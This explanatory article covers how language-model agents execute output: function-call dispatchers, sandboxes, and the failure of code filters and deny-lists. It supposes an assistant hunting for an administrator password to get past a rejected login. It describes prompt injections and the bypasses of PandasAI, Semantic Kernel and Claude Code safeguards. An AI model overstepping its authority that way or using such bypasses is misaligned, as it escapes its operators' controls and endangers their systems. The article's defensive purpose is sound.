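# Permitted function calls and sandboxes: how to act on a language model's output without trusting it

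## Agents, function calls and generated code

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, send an email or look up a price on its own. Developers let it do such things by wrapping it in an ordinary program, the *harness*, which reads what the model writes, carries out an action and passes the result back. The model and harness together make an *agent*. The harness performs all of the agent's actions on the outside world, using the harness's own permissions. An agent's safety therefore depends a good deal on how the harness treats the model's output, which nobody has reviewed and a stranger may have influenced.

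Developers have two main remedies. They can let the model choose only among functions that people have written and vetted. Or they can let the model write programs freely, and run those programs in an environment that limits what they can reach.

### The agent loop

A manager might type "Which are the top 5 countries by sales?" into a company's sales assistant. The question comes from *Examples*, in the documentation for PandasAI, a software library that has a model write Python code to answer questions about tables of data. The table in the example lists ten countries, with sales ranging from 2,100 for Spain to 7,000 for China.

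Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes what happens next as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the question, along with a list of functions, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a *function call* (many documents say *tool call*), a structured request that names one of the functions and gives its arguments. The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data.
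3. The harness runs the function.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model with the function's result added at the end.
5. The model either makes another function call or writes its answer, and the answer ends the loop.

The guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a function's description and its results, but not its code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same loop in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin adds that a single user request can set off hundreds of function calls before any answer appears. The harness appends each result to the model's next input, so that input can include a web page or a customer's email fetched by a function, and the machinery treats this text no differently from the manager's question.

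### Executing the output or reading it as a request

The most direct way to act on a model's output is to run it. Python's built-in function `exec` takes a string of text and executes it as a program. Real Python's *Python's exec()* explains that it will run any Python code. A related function, `eval`, computes a single expression and returns its value. Python's documentation warns that each function "executes arbitrary code." A shell, the program through which people type commands to an operating system, similarly executes text as commands. When a harness passes the model's text to any of these, the text runs with all the harness's permissions, so it can read the same files, use the same passwords and contact the same machines.

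The alternative is to treat the output as data. A part of the harness called the *dispatcher* looks for the requested name in its list of functions, checks the arguments, and runs code that a person wrote earlier. If the name isn't on the list, the dispatcher runs nothing.

*Generated code* is program text that a model writes while the system is running and that the harness usually executes without anyone reading it. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) made an early case for it, arguing that a program can loop over a hundred inputs and pass one function's output to the next in a single action, whereas separate function calls need one action for every input.

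Later evidence favours generated code, with qualifications. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same 309 tasks twice, once with JSON function calls and once with Python scripts that called the same functions. Scripts matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of the 14 models, though most of the gains fall within the margin of error. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points, while three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they got the line breaks wrong in any script longer than one line. Scripts helped most with long chains of calls, where the advantage reached 18.8 points for chains of a dozen or more, and with very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task needed about 70 at once, but handled 100 in a script without dropping any.

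The functions in that experiment were stand-ins that returned their own arguments, so it measured whether models produce the right calls, not whether running them is safe. The harness ran the scripts in an ordinary process on the machine, which would have run any other Python code too. The results still help explain why developers are drawn to generated code, and its appeal seems to grow with newer models. Patel and colleagues note that JSON calls remain the dominant interface in deployed agents for now.

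### Three sources of harm

*Remote code execution* means that an outsider can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Usually the outsider must first find a flaw in the software. An agent that executes its model's output makes this easier, because anyone who can steer the model can choose the program that runs.

Attackers usually steer a model through *prompt injection*, which is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow instructions its user or operator did not give. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for all such attacks, but mentions that some writers separate direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies a document or web page that the agent reads. In the sales assistant, an indirect injection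 might arrive through a sales-table field where customers enter free text.

In a harmless demonstration described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails built to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants.

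It may not be possible to fix prompt injection completely inside the model. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as explaining that a model does not distinguish data from instructions because it only predicts the next piece of text. The NCSC's own guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls such systems "inherently confusable" and tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's functions.

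Plain errors can also cause harm, without any attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant that tidies a user's files through a full shell might accidentally delete many of them. Smaller errors are easy to miss. The PandasAI documentation gives the answer to the sales question as China, United States, Japan, Germany and Australia. By its own figures, the fifth country should be the United Kingdom, with 3,200 against Australia's 2,600. Whether a model or a person made the mistake, a manager reading the answer would probably not have noticed it.

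A model can also carry out its task in ways that nobody approved. Suppose the database rejects the sales assistant's account, and the model responds by writing a program that searches the disk for an administrator's password and logs in with it. The program returns the correct five countries. Nobody planted any text and the program worked as written, but the assistant used an authority that its owner never gave it. An instruction in the prompt not to do this may help, but it is only part of the model's input and does not block the action.

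A harness usually cannot tell these cases apart, since a command that deletes a folder looks the same whether it came from an attacker, a mistake or a shortcut that went too far. It can still limit what any command can do, whatever the cause. Attackers search for gaps in those limits, so a gap that is unlikely to be hit by accident can still matter a great deal in an attack.

### Permit known functions, isolate everything else

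In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems before release to find their weaknesses, published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*. Its first finding was the use of `exec` or `eval` on a model's output with too little isolation, which the team called one of the most serious and recurring problems it met. The team observed that developers often introduce these functions to draw a chart, then extend them to arithmetic, database queries and data analysis.

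The team advised developers first to avoid `exec`, `eval` and anything similar. Instead, the application should read the model's response for its intent and map that intent to a predefined set of "safe, explicitly permitted functions". Only if the application must run code that the model writes should it do so, and then in an isolated sandbox. The team had little confidence in filters placed in front of `exec`, because an attacker can hide a command under layers of obfuscation. A month later, NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* described a flaw of this kind in PandasAI itself.

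The phrase "explicitly permitted" reflects an old distinction in computer security between allow-lists and deny-lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them as documented lists of elements that are allowed or blocked, respectively (NIST entries for "allowlist" and "blocklist"). A system with an *allow-list* refuses everything that isn't on the list, a policy NIST describes as "default deny all or allow by exception". A system with a *deny-list* lets through everything that isn't on the list. If a developer forgets an allow-list entry, some legitimate request stops working and a user complains, whereas a missing deny-list entry leaves a security hole that may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

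A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact, whatever the code contains. Under one definition in NIST's *Sandbox* entry, it blocks software from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". A sandbox of this kind is therefore also an allow-list, but it covers files, memory and network connections, whereas a list of permitted functions covers business tasks such as "rank countries by sales" or "issue a refund".

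Others give similar advice. Rempe (2025), in *LLMs Writing Code?*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that developers treat the model as an "untrusted advisor" and leave identity checks and permission to execute with trusted software. By 2026 NVIDIA's team had moved from applications with an `exec` call buried in their code to agents that include a shell by default. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* ranks arbitrary code execution as the highest-impact risk in any agent that outsiders can reach, and recommends avoiding command-line tools wherever possible. Following that recommendation would mean giving up an interface that newer models use increasingly well, according to the results of Patel and colleagues.

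### The sales assistant in three designs

**Code run directly.** The harness sends the model the table's column names and the manager's question. The model writes a few lines of Python that sort the table and keep the first five rows, and the harness runs this code with `exec`. This takes an afternoon to build and handles nearly any question about the data. But the code runs inside the harness, with access to the database password and the company network. If text planted in the table leads the model to write different code, the harness runs that too.

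**A permitted function.** A developer writes a function, `top_countries`, that sorts the table and returns as many countries as the caller requests. The model's entire contribution is this:

`{"name": "top_countries", "arguments": {"n": 5}}`

The dispatcher confirms that the function exists and that 5 is an acceptable number, then runs the developer's code. Planted text can make the model request seven countries or misreport the result to the manager, but it cannot add a new kind of action. The sorting is also always correct if the developer wrote it correctly. However, the assistant is limited to the functions it has. If the manager asks which countries have grown fastest since the spring, somebody must first write a function for that.

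**Code in a sandbox.** The model writes the same Python as in the direct design. The harness copies the sales table into an isolated environment with no passwords and no network connection, runs the code there, and takes back only what the code prints. The manager can ask about growth since the spring, or any other question that can be answered from the table. A hostile program can wreck its copy of the table, waste computing time up to the harness's limit, and print a false answer. It cannot reach the rest of the company's systems unless the sandbox has a flaw or someone has misconfigured it.

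### A database query as a hard case

The assistant might also have a function called `run_query`, whose only argument is a string of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The model writes the query and the harness sends it to the database. It is not obvious whether this counts as a function call or as generated code.

The format of a function call doesn't show how much the call can do. Anthropic lists a database query among the ordinary things that a function might carry out, and the definitions that Bolin prints from Codex include a shell. The harness declares the shell like any other function, with a name, a description and a required argument called "command". The same list includes a weather function that takes a latitude and a longitude. The harness receives requests for both functions in the same format, but a latitude can only be a number, while a command can start any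 program on the machine.

A more useful test is whether the developer fixed the range of possible effects when writing the function. If so, and the argument only selects from that range, the harness is handling a function call in the full sense. If the argument is itself a program for an interpreter to run, the harness is executing generated code, even though the code arrives in a function call. By this test, `run_query` and the Codex shell both execute generated code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a template, a predefined SQL query with placeholders for the model to fill in. For the sales question, the developer would write the whole query and leave only the number of rows open. Filling in the template remains a function call as long as the database treats the placeholder's contents as a value and never as SQL.

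Generated SQL is less risky than generated Python. In a case study of an agent that writes both, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running the Python in a sandbox with only the connections it needs, and consider a sandbox less necessary for the SQL. SQL is a specialised language that allows fewer harmful actions, and databases have their own access controls. An administrator can give the agent an account that can only read the sales table, and the database will then reject any deletion, however the query is written.

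In that arrangement, the account's permissions limit what a query can do, much as a sandbox would, but a permitted query can still read every row of the table, including rows this manager shouldn't see, or tie up the server for an hour. If `run_query` used an administrator's account, one injected sentence could erase the sales records. A reviewer can judge `top_countries` by reading its code, but has to check the account's permissions to judge `run_query`.

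## Why inspecting generated code does not make it safe to run

Instead of building a sandbox, a developer can write a filter that checks the model's code for anything dangerous, and have the harness run only what passes. This is less work, because a filter is quick to write and needs no separate environment. Filters catch some bad code, but they do much worse against a person who is trying to get past them. The maintainers of PandasAI, the library behind the sales example, found this over nearly two years.

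### The PandasAI case

PandasAI ran the model's code inside the application's own process, with some restrictions. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, mentions three kinds in its notice *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). The library blocked the import of certain modules (files of ready-made Python code), kept lists of what the code was allowed to use, and had protections against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

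NVIDIA's red team got past all of these checks, mainly through the libraries that the filter allowed. Code that analyses tables needs pandas, the usual Python library for this, so the filter has to allow it. But pandas loads other modules to do its own work, including some that deal with files and the operating system, and Python leaves those modules reachable through pandas. The filter checked only what the generated code imported by name, so the code could go through pandas to call functions that the filter would never have let it import.

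In one demonstration, NVIDIA took the language model out altogether. The team put in its place a few lines of code that returned the same hostile program whatever the question, then asked the sales question. This tests the filter under the worst assumption, that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. The team also showed that a crafted question to a real model could produce hostile code. The flaw gave remote code execution to anyone able to type questions into such an application. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a shared public catalogue.)

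The maintainers had already faced related problems. An outside researcher publicly reported the first on 29 April 2023. That August, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) described a way to execute arbitrary code through `_is_jailbreak`, a function meant to protect the library. OSV's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes another route, through a feature that generates artificial tables. It also notes that the vendor had already tried to restrict code execution after an earlier report.

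NVIDIA reported further problems on 27 June 2024, and on 16 July PandasAI's maintainers released changes that addressed NVIDIA's demonstration. NVIDIA involved CERT/CC on 22 October. On 20 November the maintainers confirmed that their changes addressed the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent an updated one that bypassed the changes. CERT/CC disclosed the flaw on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report.

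The maintainers responded by adding another check and a sandbox. PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes the check, still in beta, which tries to identify whether a query can generate malicious code. According to NVIDIA, it uses a language model to do this and can still be bypassed. The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone recognising a hostile program. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment provided by the operating system, with no network connection and with limits on files and computing resources.

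PandasAI's sandbox protects only developers who turn it on. *Privacy & Security*, a page of PandasAI's documentation, tells them to install a separate package, start the sandbox and pass it along with each question. It strongly recommends the sandbox for public-facing applications, production systems and untrusted input. VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (2026) records a new flaw that a researcher reported in March 2026. According to the report, version 3 had removed the old checks on generated code in preparation for the sandbox, but the sandbox was never made the default. If so, a developer who installed version 3.0.0 and changed nothing had neither the checks nor the sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) adds that the vendor did not respond to an early warning about the flaw.

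### The limits of any checker

It would be natural to conclude that PandasAI had a poor filter and needed a better one. The general argument against relying on filters has five steps:

1. The filter must decide, before a program runs, whether it will do something harmful, such as deleting the sales records.
2. That is a question about the program's behaviour, and endlessly many different texts can produce the same behaviour.
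3. No procedure answers such a question correctly for every program.
4. Every filter therefore lets some harmful programs through, refuses some harmless ones, or fails to reach a verdict on some.
5. An attacker who can steer the model can choose the program, and can often keep trying until one passes. So a filter that lets even a few harmful programs through may offer little protection against an attack.

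The third step rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of the functions that programs compute is *non-trivial* if some programs compute a function that has it and others do not. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the function that program computes has the property.

Rice's theorem concerns the functions that programs compute, but much the same reasoning applies to side effects such as deleting a file. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete the sales records. Take any calculation that has no outside effects, and write a program that performs the calculation and then deletes the records. This program deletes the records if and only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936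 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem does not rule out checking what a program does within a fixed time, and a harness normally sets a time limit. Whether a program deletes anything within ten seconds is decidable in principle, since one can run it for ten seconds and look. But that means running it somewhere it can do no damage, which requires a sandbox anyway, and the program might behave differently the second time, when the date or the data has changed. The theorem also does not establish how often a checker goes wrong, so a filter could be right about nearly all the code that a model writes for honest users.

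NVIDIA's program got past PandasAI's filter by using an ordinary feature of Python that the filter did not cover. Rice's theorem does not explain that failure, but it does imply that no number of patches will produce a filter that stops every harmful program and still accepts every harmless one.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot verify

A defender of filters can reply that a checker doesn't need to judge every program correctly. It could accept only programs it can prove harmless and refuse the rest. This would block all harmful code, along with some harmless code.

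Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe, but such a checker could accept very little ordinary Python. A Python program can work out the name of a function while it is running and then call it, so the text may not reveal what a given line will do, and the checker has to refuse that line. It also has to refuse calls into unanalysed libraries and most ways of moving from one object to another. What remains is mostly arithmetic, comparisons and calls to vetted functions, so the checker has become an allow-list of language features.

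The developers of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, moved in this direction after their own filter failed. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. Its search function took the name of a city, which the framework pasted into a line of Python and passed to `eval`. The argument could therefore contain code, even though the call looked like the safe kind of function call.

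The framework had three defences. It parsed the line into a syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure, and accepted only a single expression of one kind. It searched the tree for names on a deny-list. It also removed Python's built-in functions before running the code. Microsoft's researchers got past all three, because a hostile program can be written as one expression, the deny-list omitted several important names, and code could do the same things without the built-in functions. A single prompt let them start a program of their choice on the machine that ran the agent.

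The repaired filter permits only listed functions and listed kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. An expression may refer by name only to the record it is examining. The developers kept a deny-list of risky attributes as an extra layer. The result is more a small language for filtering records than Python, and a reviewer can judge it by asking what each permitted feature can do, much as with a list of permitted functions.

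That works for picking out hotels in Paris, but it is much harder for general data analysis, where generated code was appealing because the model could use all of pandas. PandasAI had allow-lists too, but permitting a whole library also permitted whatever that library could reach. Developers who accept a smaller language can also build it from scratch, with an interpreter that gives generated code only the functions they choose, instead of removing features from Python until it seems safe.

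### Deny-lists in practice

Semantic Kernel's deny-list is only one example and may not be typical. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 deny-lists that developers had written to block shell commands in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The lists came from project settings on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contained 13,332 rules in total.

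Agents of this kind typically have a harness that refuses commands on a deny-list, runs those on an allow-list, and refers the rest to the user or to a second model. Users approve 93% of the requests they see, according to a description of Claude Code cited by Chen and Lin, so referring a command to them often has the same effect as allowing it. The agent therefore depends mostly on the deny-list to block dangerous commands.

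A deny-list rule matches the wording of a command, but its author usually wants to prevent an effect. Chen and Lin therefore first inferred which effects each list was meant to prevent. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For example, if a list blocked at least one command because it would read a certain kind of file, they assumed its author wanted to block reading files of that kind. They then looked for other commands on a standard Linux system that could do the same thing but that the list allowed.

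Their program, ShellSieve, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose candidates from each command's documentation. It ran every candidate in a sandbox containing marked test files, then checked what had happened to the files. When a candidate failed, the model could try up to five times to repair it. The researchers did not use another model to judge the candidates, because it could make the same kinds of mistakes as the first. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model usage, which suggests an attacker could search for gaps cheaply.

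Most lists that tried to block an operation missed at least one command that performs it. The share that did so ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects sometimes did better, but the share stayed above 44% in every group, whether Chen and Lin grouped the projects by popularity or by agent.

A list needed 217 more commands on average to block reading completely, but only three to block changing permissions. Less widely used commands and commands with several uses were more likely to get past the lists. Those with several uses typically got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that performed only one of the seven operations. Chen and Lin suggest that developers leave versatile commands off their lists because they need them for legitimate work. Few of the gaps in the lists involved hidden abilities. Among commands whose short user guide mentioned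 an operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

"Missed at least one command" is a demanding standard, and Chen and Lin had to infer what each list's author wanted. They also assumed an attacker who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. Someone who wrote a list only to prevent accidents might be content to block the usual deletion command, since a model that deletes files by mistake will probably use that one. The standard is fair for a list meant to resist attack, because an attacker needs only one gap. The figures are likely to be too low, because the model will have overlooked some bypasses and the study left out network operations such as sending stolen data elsewhere.

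### Asking a second model

PandasAI's security agent is one of a growing number of checks in which one model inspects what another proposes to do. A model can take into account a command's purpose as well as its wording, and repeated approval requests don't fatigue it. It might well detect a malicious program that contains none of the names on a deny-list.

But a model that inspects code is also a procedure, so the limits on checkers apply to it too. Unlike a simple filter, it may also be swayed by text that an attacker put in the program to influence both it and the original model. Chen and Lin point out that such judges still work from the text of the command, and can be misled by their own false beliefs or by text crafted to manipulate them. A low error rate on everyday requests would be only modest reassurance, because an attacker's requests would be different.

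The harness also has to select which commands to send to the inspector. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of commands that can execute arbitrary code. It sends these to a model for inspection even if the user's own allow-list would have approved them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can also execute arbitrary code, and reported this to Anthropic. A user who had put that utility on the allow-list would have unintentionally bypassed the inspector.

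### What filtering is still good for

NVIDIA considers filtering worth adding as a layer around a sandbox because it reduces opportunistic attacks, but warns that relying on it alone creates a false sense of security. When a filter refuses a program, it can also alert operators to unusual activity. If the filter misses the next one, little harm is done as long as the sandbox contains the program.

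A filter can also help the model write better code. Pigment (2026) describes a sandbox for generated code with an optional check for patterns such as forbidden imports. Each rule has a short description, so the harness can tell the agent what was unsafe and why. The company treated the check as advice, and it ran only when the harness called it. A filter used this way can be useful even if it is incomplete, because when it misses something, the agent loses only feedback and the sandbox's limits still apply.

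The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes the case where an application passes a model's output straight to a shell, `exec` or `eval`. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which has an entry called Unexpected Code Execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises that entry as running unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review". A developer who counts an automatic filter as review could read this wording as approval for the kind of design that failed at PandasAI.

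Improper output handling ranked fifth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows it in tenth place on the 2026 list, with excessive agency, roughly the risk of giving a model more power than it needs, in third. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that running a model's output has become safer, because the list ranks risks relative to one another. One incident can also involve several of them. For example, a hijacked agent with a shell involves prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, its founder, Steve Wilson, urged developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

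## How a model's request becomes a permitted function call

The dispatcher, the part of the harness that checks and runs function calls, is one place to enforce controls. Checking these calls is easier than filtering generated code, because people can read and test every function before any model uses it.

### One call through the dispatcher

Suppose the developer of the sales assistant adds a year to `top_countries`, and the company has figures for 2020 to 2026. The developer declares the function in a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts:

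```
{"name": "top_countries",
 "description": "Rank countries by sales in one year",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "n": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50},
     "year": {"type": "integer",
              "enum": [2020, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026]}},
   "required": ["n", "year"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

A manager asks for the top 5 countries in 2025. The request then goes through eight steps:

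1. The harness sends the model the question and the schema.
2. The model writes a request that names `top_countries` and gives the arguments 5 and 2025.
3. The harness parses the request, which means splitting the text into a name and a set of values. If the text isn't valid JSON, the harness stops here.
4. The dispatcher looks up the name in its table of functions. If the name isn't there, nothing runs.
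5. The dispatcher checks the arguments. Both must be whole numbers, the count must lie between 1 and 50, the year must be one of the seven, and there must be no extra arguments.
6. The dispatcher checks whether this user may see this data.
7. The dispatcher runs the developer's code on the checked values.
8. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes an answer or makes another call.

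The model controls the text in step 2 and its own reply in step 8. Ordinary code carries out every step in between, taking the model's text as input. An attacker who has taken over the model can choose the function name and the values passed to it, and can misreport the result to the manager. The attacker cannot skip a check or change what the function does.

Many model services can force the text in step 2 to fit the schema. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. With *schema-constrained output*, the service works out which tokens could still lead to a valid request and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, when the model writes the year, it can only write one of the seven years listed in the schema.

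This prevents malformed requests, but the harness should still check the arguments, because a service may enforce only part of a schema, such as the types but not the ranges. The constraint can also turn an obvious failure into a plausible mistake. If the manager asks about 2012, the model cannot write 2012, so it must either decline to call the function or pick a year the manager didn't ask about. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports a related result for tasks that needed several calls. Models in dedicated function-calling modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, against 21 for models given ordinary text prompts.

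The check of the user's rights in step 6 requires the user's identity, which the harness should take from the login session. If the schema had a `user` argument for the model to fill in, planted text could change it, and a manager for Europe might see the figures for Asia. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system that verifies the human sender of every incoming message. In its tests, this blocked impersonation attempts that a policy that checks only the action would have missed.

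Developers can also reduce the model's role in the last step, delivering the result. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) studied a deployed agent that turns requests into filters on a table, and tested four older models on 339 requests each. When the models retyped the resulting table in their answers, they got 17% to 72% of the answers right. When they supplied only the filter's arguments and an ordinary program delivered the rows, 67% to 93% of the answers were right. A sales assistant that delivered results through a program would print the ranking exactly as the function returned it, and a hijacked model could at most add misleading text around it.

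### Counting the permitted calls

The schema for `top_countries` allows 50 counts and 7 years, so it admits 50 × 7 = 350 distinct calls. A developer could run all 350 in a few seconds and compare the results with the sales records, a complete test that few programs allow.

Suppose the developer adds a text filter of up to 100 characters so that managers can narrow the list. With the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the function allows about 2 × 10^200 calls, too many for anyone to test or read.

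The many possible texts become dangerous when the function has to interpret them. If it only compares the text with the names of regions, a reviewer can see from a few lines of code that almost every text matches nothing. But managers will soon want "Europe except Spain" or "sales above 3,000 and growing". To support such requests, the developer has to define a grammar and write an interpreter for it, so the function now accepts a small programming language. Adding narrow arguments is often safer. A choice of six regions and ten minimum sales figures would cover many of the same questions and admit 350 × 6 × 10 = 21,000 calls, which a computer can still test one by one.

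With these limits, we can state exactly what a list of permitted functions guarantees. Let E(f, a) be the set of all effects that function f can have when it runs on arguments a. If every action the agent takes must go through the dispatcher, then every effect the agent has on the outside world belongs to E(f, a) for some function f on the list and some arguments a that the dispatcher accepted. Each function must also do only what its reviewers think it does. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's intentions or intelligence, so it holds equally for a confused model and for one that an attacker controls. It covers only the effects of single calls, so a series of permitted calls may still add up to something harmful.

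### Functions that do more than they should

The condition about correctly written functions is easy to break. Suppose the developer implements the text filter in the quickest way that Python offers:

```
def top_countries(n, year, where):
    rows = [row for row in sales[year] if eval(where)]
    rows.sort(key=lambda row: row.sales, reverse=True)
    return rows[:n]
```

This handles "sales above 3,000" easily. The schema describes `where` as text of up to 100 characters, and the dispatcher performs every check correctly, but `eval` then runs the text as Python with the harness's permissions. E(f, a) now includes nearly anything a Python program could do on that machine, so the guarantee is worthless. The hotel search in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had a flaw of this kind. Even if a harness has fifty functions, one like this is enough to remove its protection, because the attacker picks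 which function to call.

Other functions have side effects that their descriptions leave out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function whose description mentions only writing a file. Its code also reports the size of each file to a service that collects usage statistics. That may be fine for a public project, but it could leak private information about a secret one. The risk grows when developers use functions that other people wrote. Thousands of servers now offer functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and some keep their code private.

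Adam and colleagues propose to check function bodies automatically. Their analysis reads a function's code and lists every kind of effect it might have, such as writing files or contacting the network. It cannot always determine which file a function will write, because the model may supply the path at run time. Developers therefore also wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path against a policy for that call. The harness then rejects functions with unwrapped effects unless the policy explicitly allows them. Given the limits on checkers, the analysis errs towards caution and may list effects that never happen. A prototype found unprotected effects in a real third-party server, but the approach still depends on many developers changing their code.

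### How often models choose the wrong call

Only one of the 350 permitted calls is exactly right for the manager's question, but the dispatcher accepts all 350, so it matters how often models pick a wrong one.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* introduced the best-known test of this ability, which gives a model a request and a set of functions, then checks the calls it makes. Patel and colleagues drew their 309 tasks from its fourth version. With JSON function calls, their 14 models got between 66.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 86.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the tasks right. Newer models did not clearly do better. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 72% to 76%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9%.

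*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) measured different kinds of error separately, testing five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese with 63 functions to choose from. Of the requests that needed a function, the models left out a required call in 14% to 34% and gave a wrong argument in another 17% to 21%. The set also included 500 requests designed to elicit a call the models shouldn't make, and the models made it in 19% to 33% of those. Dates and periods caused more wrong arguments than anything else in every model, so wrong arguments are a particular risk for a function that takes a year.

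These rates depend heavily on the test. When Xu and colleagues used a larger share of easy requests, wrong arguments fell to 8–12% and needless calls to 4–13%. Both tests predate the newest models, which may do better.

Strict scoring probably also overstates the practical problem. Patel and colleagues ignored capitalization and punctuation but otherwise required every argument to match the expected one. In the deployed agent that filtered tables, one model's arguments differed in 92 of 338 cases, but 70 of those 92 calls still selected exactly the right rows.

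The dispatcher catches only some errors. According to *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), most models consistently produce both arguments of the wrong type and arguments with the wrong value. A type check stops a year written as "last year", but accepts 2024 in place of 2025. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, between malformed calls, which produce an error that the model can respond to, and valid but wrong calls, which run without one.

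A silent error can then spoil later calls. Noorain and colleagues tested one small model on tasks of six calls. It got 57% of its calls right when given a correct history, but only 18% when it worked from its own earlier results. Most of this drop comes from reusing earlier wrong values, not from the model becoming confused. A later call that uses a wrong value counts as wrong, even if the model follows its instructions perfectly from there. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 such steps.

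A developer can make wrong arguments easier to notice by having the harness print them above the answer, as in "Top 5 countries by sales, 2024". For functions that spend money or delete records, the developer may want a person to confirm the arguments before the function runs.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A function call usually runs with the harness's permissions. The sales assistant's harness, for example, might log in to the database with an account that can read every region's sales, because it serves managers from all regions. Anyone who can get the assistant to name a region can then read that region's sales. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that a program can use its permissions on a resource just by naming the resource, without showing why it should have access in this case.

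In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which the user had no permission to change. Because that file was in the same system directory, the compiler was able to overwrite the billing records. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*, because it used authority it held for one purpose to serve someone else's.

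*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem. The harness holds the user's permissions, but the model names the files and commands the harness uses them on. Planted text that influences the model can therefore make the harness use those permissions on a target the user never mentioned.

Checking the user's rights stops the European manager from reaching the Asian figures, but it doesn't help when the user has many more rights than the task needs. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a date calculation may also have the right to change the company's login system. The remedy is to give the agent only the permissions the task requires, an old principle known as *least privilege*. For a question about sales in 2025, the harness could set the year in advance, which would cut the permitted calls from 350 to 50.

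### CapScope: permissions for one task and one agent

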